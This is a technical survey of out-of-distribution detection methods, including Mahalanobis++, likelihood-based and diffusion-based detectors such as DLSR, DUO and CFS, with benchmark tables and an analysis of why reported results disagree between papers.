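The Mahalanobis distance works well with some encoders and badly with others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this difference to the length of the embeddings. If each class were a Gaussian in a thousand or so dimensions, its embeddings would all have nearly the same length. But in SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, lengths varied widely within and between classes.

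A shared covariance fits poorly when classes differ in variance. Suppose that along one direction, a class with long embeddings has variance 99 and an equally common class with short embeddings has variance 1, so the shared variance is 50. An ID input 15 away from the first mean scores 4.5 despite being only 1.5 standard deviations out, while an OOD input 7 away from the second mean scores 0.98 despite being 7 standard deviations out.

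Müller and Hein found that short embeddings in SwinV2-B had low OOD scores whether they came from ID or OOD images. This also explains some obvious misses. For example, a plain black image activates the network very little, so its embedding is short and the detector accepts it as ID.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the score. They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95 for all 44 and for four individual models.

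| Encoder | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Scaling helped in 41 of the 44 cases. Two of the three exceptions were "augreg" models, whose embedding lengths already varied about as little as expected under a Gaussian. On 17 kinds of synthetic noise, the unscaled detector failed 5, 10 and 14 tests with three different encoders, and the scaled one failed none.

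Scaling also spread false alarms more evenly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the SwinV2-B detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. If false alarms fell on classes at random, roughly 900 classes would have at least one, so some classes still get more false alarms than chance would explain.

Scaling embeddings to length 1 isn't always best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides each embedding by its length raised to a power $\beta$, where 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 gives the Mahalanobis++ scaling. The best $\beta$ varied widely between encoders and OOD datasets. Choosing $\beta$ for each encoder from ID data alone gave an average FPR95 of 35.3% over 12 encoders, compared with 36.0% for $\beta = 1$ and 37.2% for no scaling. Most builders could probably use $\beta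 = 1$ with little increase in FPR95.

### Why OOD images can have a higher likelihood

A generative model of pixels can estimate a density without prototypes, classes or Gaussian clusters. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these models can assign higher densities to OOD images than to in-distribution ones. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns images into noise and gives an exact density for each image. They reported the negative log density in bits per dimension, so lower values mean a higher likelihood.

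| Training data | ID test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave the average house-number image a far higher likelihood than the average photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

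Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside" CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values but less variation. SVHN's pixel variance was 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In a one-dimensional example where ID and OOD values both have mean 0 but their variances are 1 and 0.25, the squared distance from the mean contributes 0.5 to the average ID score and only 0.125 to the average OOD score. Diffusion reconstruction reversed the order on the same two distributions.

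The input with the highest density can be one that never occurs. Almost all samples from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in each dimension lie about 55 from its centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of one uniform colour had a higher likelihood than images from any of their datasets. Similarly, when a prototype is an average, the input that matches it best can be one that never occurs.

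A model can assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers yet never generate one. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain that the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with high density but tiny volume is rarely sampled. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a Gaussian at 0 with standard deviation 1, and 0.1% in a narrow one at 10 with standard deviation 0.0001. The density at 10 is ten times the density at 0, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the narrow Gaussian. Simple images can occupy such a narrow peak because they vary in fewer ways than complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in enough directions.

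Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame errors in the fitted models, and others argue that low-level features shared between datasets dominate the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of correction, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for image complexity.

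### Likelihood on embeddings

If low-level features are the problem, computing the likelihood on embeddings should help, because a good encoder discards much of the colour, texture and background. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this with a diffusion model in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The model still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but this order reversed when it was trained on embeddings from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

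The detector encodes an image and then follows a smooth path from the embedding to pure noise, whose density is known. It adds up how much the surrounding space stretches or shrinks along the path, then combines that total with the noise density to get the embedding's density. The path comes from a small diffusion model trained only on in-distribution embeddings. A second version also uses the classifier's predicted class.

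The main tests used ImageNet as the ID dataset and OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O as the OOD datasets. The table shows average AUROC for several encoders. ViM, one of the strongest earlier detectors, combines the part of an embedding outside the main ID directions with the classifier's outputs.

| Encoder | Diffusion, no labels | Diffusion, with classes | KNN | Mahalanobis | ViM |
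|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | – | 0.931 | – | – |

With the ViT encoder, diffusion likelihood was the best method that didn't use labels. The version with classes had an FPR95 of 17.1%, narrowly beating every other detector, including ViM (18.1%) and Mahalanobis (19.5%).

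Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood on embeddings can match leading detectors. This holds for ViT and DINOv2, but on the five other supervised encoders they tried, both diffusion versions had a lower AUROC than KNN and Mahalanobis. They attribute the weaker results on convolutional networks to longer embeddings, but that does not seem to explain the results on Swin and DeiT, which are transformers with at most 1,024 features.

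They also tried to recognise tumours in microscope images after training only on tumour-free tissue. With Uni, an encoder trained on microscope images, diffusion reached an AUROC of 0.894 and KNN 0.884. With another pathology encoder, KNN scored higher, at 0.853 against 0.815 for diffusion. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs gave about 0.61 with either method, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score.

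Training the diffusion model took about 12 minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card. It then scored 1,500 embeddings per second, or 0.67 milliseconds each, not counting the encoder. That is about three times as long as Fang and colleagues' landmark detector took, though on different hardware. The 0.67 milliseconds is calculated from throughput, so an input scored on its own would probably take longer.

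### Does a better density model detect better?

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 embeddings and found that those with a better fit to ID data detected OOD inputs more accurately. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the opposite with a ResNet-50. They started from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. The fit to ID data got worse at every step, but detection improved, so the prototype score beat the density estimate for that encoder. Lee and colleagues had found Mahalanobis better than Euclidean distance with a network trained on CIFAR-10, so which score works better depends on the encoder.

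Li and colleagues argue that an ID density alone can't determine the ideal score, which also depends on where OOD inputs lie. In their example, ID values have mean 0, OOD values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct ID density flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values gives 0.921, the best possible, but a builder can't know to do that without information about the OOD data.

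Neither kind of score can detect a difference that the encoder has discarded. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the out-of-distribution class. The dogs' embeddings overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

### Which score suits which data

Prototypes are safer than density estimates when each cluster has few examples. The mean of 20 examples is off by only about 22% of the cluster's standard deviation along each dimension, but a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to determine from 20 examples. If there are many clusters, it helps to pool their examples and estimate one shared covariance matrix. A hundred clusters of 20 provide 2,000 examples, which is usually enough to make the shared matrix invertible, though not to estimate it precisely.

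When clusters differ in spread, a density estimate works better than prototypes alone. The prototype bank should at least store each cluster's spread, which adds only one number to a prototype of 512 numbers. A shared covariance can't replace these per-cluster values because it treats every cluster as having the same spread, although scaling embeddings to length 1 often makes the spreads more alike.

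Densities are harder to estimate in high dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so it gives the most weight to directions in which ID data hardly varies, which may be mostly noise. *ReMaD* drops these directions. But Janiak and colleagues found that one vision transformer owed its best results mainly to low-variance directions. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions, but they needed OOD data to find them, and the best choice for one OOD dataset was worse for others. Without OOD data, plain distance is a reasonable baseline to try alongside Mahalanobis++. A diagonal covariance, which the diffusion-based detector CFS uses, is a compromise that keeps each feature's variance but ignores correlations.

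A density model is better when you need calibrated probabilities, provided it fits the data. If a class is Gaussian with two features, the chance that an ID input from it has a Mahalanobis score above $s$ is $e^{-s/2}$. In the earlier example, the input at (4, 0) would be unremarkable because 61% of ID inputs score higher, while only 1.1% score higher than the input at (0, 3). Müller and Hein's results show that real embeddings often have far more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts, so these percentages can be badly wrong. Ranking a score among held-out ID scores gives a more reliable false-alarm rate, and it works equally well for prototypes. Neither score gives the probability that an input is OOD, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are and what they look like.

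Stored examples have a clear advantage when a user needs to see the nearest known example. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, trust a classifier's prediction only if enough training embeddings lie within a set distance of the input. The search for those embeddings also identifies their training images, so a program could display them next to the input. An averaged prototype has no image of its own, but the builder can store a link to the training example closest to it. A chemist could then compare a flagged molecule with the nearest known one, whereas a diffusion likelihood would give only a number.

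## Can generative detectors be made fast without prototypes?

Generative detectors can be fast without prototypes if they don't reconstruct every pixel. Some reconstruct a short list of features, and others take a measurement from the diffusion model without completing a reconstruction. The fastest score an image in about one pass through a neural network, as a prototype detector does. Their accuracy is harder to judge because studies report very different results for the same detectors.

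### Reconstructing 720 numbers instead of an image

DLSR, the layer-wise detector from Yang and colleagues, applies diffusion to an embedding. It scores an image in four steps:

1. Run the image through EfficientNet-b4, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and take the outputs of its first five stages.
2. Average each output over all positions in the image, standardise the five resulting vectors, and join them into a list of 720 numbers.
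3. Add noise to the list and remove it with a small diffusion network.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors at each stage. The OOD score is minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more OOD.

The diffusion network also needs few steps, because starting from levels 3 to 10 of the 100 noise levels worked best. At level 1, the noise changed the features so little that the network rebuilt ID and OOD features equally well, and high levels removed too much of the input.

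With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, DLSR processed 999 images per second, compared with 11.4 for DDPM-OOD, which rebuilds pixels. A second comparison used EfficientNet-b4 for every detector. The last column shows each detector's time minus that of MSP, which only reads the classifier's highest class probability.

| Detector | Images per second | Milliseconds per image | Extra time over MSP |
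|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1,061 | 0.94 | – |
| DLSR | 961 | 1.04 | 0.10 ms |
| KNN | 920 | 1.09 | 0.14 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 675 | 1.48 | 0.54 ms |

Rebuilding the features took slightly less time than searching the training set, and both took far less time than running the encoder. Yang and colleagues attribute the slow Mahalanobis result to computing the covariance matrix. But a detector can compute that matrix once, at build time, so the slowness probably comes from the implementation and not the method.

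DLSR saves little memory compared with KNN. Its network has 16 blocks that each expand 720 numbers to 1,440 and shrink them back, which implies about 33 million weights, or 133 megabytes at four bytes each. KNN would need 144 megabytes to store 720 numbers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while 100 prototypes would need 0.3 megabytes.

DLSR averaged an AUROC of 0.997 over seven OOD datasets, compared with 0.782 for DDPM-OOD. Part of this gain comes from DLSR's encoder, which was pretrained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, while DDPM-OOD's pixel model was trained only on CIFAR-10. The diffusion network also mattered, because AUROC fell to 0.812 when Yang and colleagues replaced it with an autoencoder and kept the same features.

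DLSR was also more accurate than KNN, with an average AUROC of 0.993 against 0.927 for CIFAR-10 and 0.972 against 0.624 for CIFAR-100. However, KNN used features from SimCLR, which trains a network by comparing altered copies of images. The two detectors shared a network design but probably not embeddings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of the features.

### Measuring how the denoiser behaves

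A denoiser can reveal an unusual input without finishing a reconstruction. DiffPath moves an image from clean to noisy in about ten steps and, at each step, records a number that summarises the network's noise estimate. One version condenses these numbers and the changes between them into six statistics, fits a density to the statistics of in-distribution images, and flags inputs with low density.

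Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test for symmetry instead. A mirrored face is still a plausible face, so a denoiser trained on faces should treat both versions alike. The detector transforms a noisy image $x_t$, runs the network, reverses the transformation on the output and compares the result with the output for the original:

$$R_g(x_t) = \lVert g^{-1} s(g\,x_t) - s(x_t) \rVert^2 .$$

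Here $g$ is the transformation and $s$ is the network's output at that noise level. A larger difference means the image is more OOD. The default set of transformations contains two flips, two rotations, two one-pixel shifts and the unchanged image. With the reference pass, this takes eight passes per noise level, though the pass for the unchanged image is redundant because it repeats the reference.

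This test works only if the network's symmetry is imperfect. Training encourages symmetric behaviour on inputs like the training data but does little to enforce it on other inputs, so the symmetry can break on OOD images. If the network had exact symmetry built in, the difference would be zero for every input and the detector would fail. Rouzoumka and colleagues also warn that the test may work less well on data with a strong natural orientation.

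EigenScore measures uncertainty. If a small change in the noisy input changes the denoiser's estimate a lot, several different clean inputs could have produced what the network received. For a noisy input $z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ and an ideal denoiser $D_{\text{id}}$, the relationship is exact:

$$\text{Cov}(x \mid z) = \sigma^2 \, \frac{\partial D_{\text{id}}(z)}{\partial z}.$$

The left side is the covariance of the clean inputs that could have produced $z$. It ranks inputs correctly in the earlier example with ID values of −1 and +1 and an OOD value of 0, where the variance is $1 - \tanh^2(z/\sigma^2)$ and is highest midway between the ID values. At $\sigma = 2$, where reconstruction error ranked them wrongly, the average variance is 0.83 for OOD inputs and 0.80 for ID inputs. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the averages are further apart, at 0.36 and 0.07. Javid and colleagues prove that the OOD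 average is higher at every noise level in this example.

EigenScore looks for the directions with the most uncertainty, which takes thousands of passes. It therefore improves on the reconstruction score without being fast.

### DUO: reconstruction error plus sensitivity

Javid and colleagues designed DUO to estimate sensitivity with far fewer passes. It measures the response of an intermediate layer instead of the final output, because later layers can weaken the signal.

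The detector adds noise to the image and nudges the result forwards and backwards along 32 random directions. It records how the chosen layer responds and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of those responses, which measure the amount of change in the strongest directions. Doing this at three noise levels takes 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 passes. Another five passes give one-step reconstruction errors at five noise levels, for a total of 197.

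DUO standardises both measurements on 500 ID images and combines them:

$$s(x) = \gamma\, z_R(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_J(x),$$

where $z_R$ is the reconstruction error, $z_J$ is the sensitivity and a higher score means more OOD. The builder has no OOD data for choosing $\gamma$ or the layer, so DUO uses rotated and flipped ID images as substitutes. The resulting weight on reconstruction ranged from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA.

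On 12 pairs of datasets, DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best earlier method tested. Each part alone did worse:

| Score | Average AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CelebA as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error only | 0.704 | 0.148 | 0.697 |
| Sensitivity only | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.501 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 |

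Sensitivity makes up for the failure of reconstruction error on the first pair, where house numbers are easier to reconstruct than photographs. On the second pair, sensitivity is no better than chance, and adding it to reconstruction error gives a worse result than reconstruction error alone.

When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using real OOD images instead of rotated photographs, average AUROC rose to 0.920. Rotated photographs are therefore a useful but imperfect substitute.

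### CFS: one pass and two stored lists

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, reduce the work to a single pass. Their detector, CFS (Canonical Feature Snapshots), never uses the diffusion model's output image. It works as follows:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the image, about 8% of the strength of the image signal.
2. Run the noisy image once through a frozen diffusion model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed.
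3. Take the activations from one block in the first half of the network and another near the end.
4. For each channel in a block, compute the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the image.
5. Compare these numbers with their stored means and variances over ID training images.

If a block gives $D$ numbers $z_j$, with ID means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{v_j}.$$

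The OOD score is the average of the two blocks' scores. ID inputs score about 1 on average, and higher scores mean more OOD. For example, suppose a block has two features, with ID means 2 and 10 and variances 1 and 4. For an input with the values 3 and 14, the block's score is (1/1 + 16/4)/2 = 2.5.

A block with 256 channels gives 512 numbers, so its stored means and variances take only 4 kilobytes, but the diffusion model still has to stay in memory. With batches of 128 images, CFS used 0.79 gigabytes at its peak, compared with 0.66 for DDPM-OOD with the same model. CFS therefore saves time, but it can't save memory by unloading its generative model, as a prototype detector can.

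Rouzoumka and colleagues choose the blocks using only ID images, preferring those whose features differ a lot between images but change little when the same image gets different random noise. On one diffusion model, the chosen pair reached an average AUROC of 0.886, while the best pair in hindsight reached 0.895.

The amount of noise matters more than exactly which blocks are used. Light noise worked well over a broad range, but with heavy noise AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance.

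### A comparison on the same diffusion model

Detectors often look better because they use a better diffusion model. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore gave every detector the same model, image preparation, data splits and scale of noise levels, and counted the passes each one made. They repeated the test with two diffusion model designs, improved-diffusion and EDM.

CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each served as the ID dataset and were paired with the other two, with CIFAR-100 and with a texture collection, for 12 pairs in total. In the main test, all the detectors used models trained on CIFAR-10, even when SVHN or CelebA was the ID dataset. MSMA, another baseline, records the size of the network's noise estimates at several noise levels.

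| Detector | Passes | AUROC, improved-diffusion | AUROC, EDM | Milliseconds per image, improved-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS, two blocks | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 3.2 |
| CFS, late block only | 1 | 0.886 | 0.919 | 3.2 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 19.5 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 19.7 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 16.3 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 724.8 |

The times come from a laptop GPU with batches of 128. At those rates, a million images would take CFS about 53 minutes and DDPM-OOD 8.4 days. CFS uses 1/364 as many passes but is only about 227 times as fast, because pooling and scoring the features also take time.

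A separate test gives clearer evidence that the network's internal features hold more useful information than its output. The test used a diffusion model built from transformer blocks. Scoring the pixel error of the model's output after one pass gave an AUROC of 0.778, while scoring the activations of a late block gave 0.891 at the same noise level and with the same number of passes.

CFS does well mainly when the ID data is uniform. On EDM, it averaged 0.99 with either SVHN or CelebA as ID but only 0.77 with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look very different. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it scored 0.665 when CIFAR-100 was OOD and 0.468 when CelebA was. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the two-block version averaged 0.690 over three OOD datasets and scored 0.525, close to chance, on the near-OOD collection SSB-hard.

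The comparison with DLSR also needs care, because its average covers only four of the 12 dataset pairs in the CFS average. Rouzoumka and colleagues list an average of 0.962 for both DLSR, scored by squared error, and CFS with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. On the four shared pairs, CFS averages 0.896. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DLSR reached 0.875 and CFS 0.629. DLSR's encoder learned to distinguish labelled objects, which probably helps with that pair.

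### Why do studies disagree about DDPM-OOD?

Average AUROC for the same detector varies greatly between the papers on GEPC, DUO and CFS:

| Detector | GEPC paper, 9 pairs | DUO paper, 12 pairs | CFS paper, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.550 to 0.559 |
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.778 to 0.792 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.784 | 0.616 to 0.774 |
| EigenScore | – | 0.838 | – |
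| DUO | – | 0.897 | – |
| CFS | – | – | 0.887 to 0.916 |

The choice of datasets doesn't explain why the DUO, GEPC and CFS papers disagree about DDPM-OOD, because all three cover the same nine pairs. Each pair has CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA as ID and another of these datasets or CIFAR-100 as OOD. DDPM-OOD averages 0.886 across the pairs in the DUO paper, 0.742 in the GEPC paper and about 0.56 in the CFS paper.

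The choice of diffusion models explains part of the difference in results. Javid and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each ID dataset, while the main CFS test used only CIFAR-10 models. A model trained on CIFAR-10 would not be expected to reconstruct CelebA's faces better than SVHN's house numbers, and with CelebA as ID and SVHN as OOD, its AUROC was 0.059 or lower.

But the disagreement remains when the model matches the ID data. Rouzoumka and colleagues repeated their test with models trained on CelebA, so their results include six of the nine pairs with a matching model: three with CIFAR-10 as ID and three with CelebA. These are the averages over those six pairs:

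| Reconstruction score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD in the DUO paper | 0.841 |
| DUO's own pixel error, without sensitivity | 0.687 |
| DDPM-OOD in the CFS paper, improved-diffusion | 0.518 |
| DDPM-OOD in the CFS paper, EDM | 0.478 |

How each study measures error probably explains much of the rest. Graham and colleagues' original detector uses LPIPS as well as pixel error, while the CFS version uses pixel error alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the CFS version scored 0.132 and 0.124, close to the 0.148 for DUO's own pixel error. The DUO paper lists DDPM-OOD itself at 0.944 on that pair. Javid and colleagues don't say which error measure produced this figure, but a feature comparison such as LPIPS would explain it, since LPIPS did far better than pixel error on this pair in Graham and colleagues' tests.

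The figures in the GEPC paper come from earlier benchmarks, and it is unclear which models produced them. The GEPC paper describes them as results from a single CelebA model, but the CFS paper lists the same figures under models trained for each ID dataset.

CFS therefore beat a weakened version of DDPM-OOD by more than 0.3. That lead would probably shrink if DDPM-OOD had its original error measure and a model trained on the ID data. CFS would still be faster, because adding LPIPS only makes DDPM-OOD slower. Neither the DUO paper nor the CFS paper tests the other detector, so there is no direct comparison of their accuracy.

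### CFS as a bank with one prototype

CFS is close to a prototype detector. It stores the average ID embedding as one prototype for the whole dataset and scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance from that prototype, using a diagonal covariance. The diffusion model serves only as the encoder. Fitting CFS took 27 seconds with improved-diffusion, and 100 ID images gave about the same accuracy as the full set.

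Like a single prototype, the detector can also make an OOD input midway between two ID groups look more typical than inputs from either group. CIFAR-10's varied classes may cause a milder form of this problem.

Rouzoumka and colleagues tested other ways to summarise the same features. The last two columns show the lowest AUROC for each ID dataset, averaged over the three datasets.

| What the detector stores | AUROC, improved-diffusion | AUROC, EDM | Worst pairs, improved-diffusion | Worst pairs, EDM |
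|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean and its variances | 0.886 | 0.916 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
| One mean and a full covariance | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.823 | 0.862 |
| A small mixture of Gaussians | 0.860 | 0.912 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Individual ID examples (KNN) | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.862 | 0.904 |

Storing individual examples worked best in every column and helped most on the hardest pairs, which suggests that a single mean loses useful detail about the ID data. Adding a few centres doesn't always fix this, since the mixture, which allows several, did slightly worse than one mean. A mixture also estimates the weight and spread of each cluster, and errors in those estimates may have cancelled the benefit of the extra centres. A plain nearest-prototype rule wouldn't need those estimates, but the experiment didn't include one.

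### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a prototype bank with a fast generative detector on the same encoder. The KNN test above comes closest, but both of its scores use stored ID features and neither reconstructs anything. DLSR reconstructs its features, but its KNN baseline used different training.

A fair test could give DLSR's 720-dimensional embeddings to its diffusion network, a full KNN search, and prototype banks of several sizes, all built from the same ID images. Timing the scoring separately from the encoder would show how much time each method adds. The test should include near-OOD pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the easy pairs leave little room for improvement.

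The evidence on molecules has the same gap. Shen and colleagues showed that PGR-MOOD is much faster than rebuilding a whole molecular graph, but a diffusion model could rebuild a molecule's embedding instead. Such a detector would avoid the long graph reconstruction and the FGW search for matching atoms. It would still need an encoder that places unfamiliar molecules away from familiar ones, and GR-MOOD's overlapping scores suggest that finding one may be difficult.
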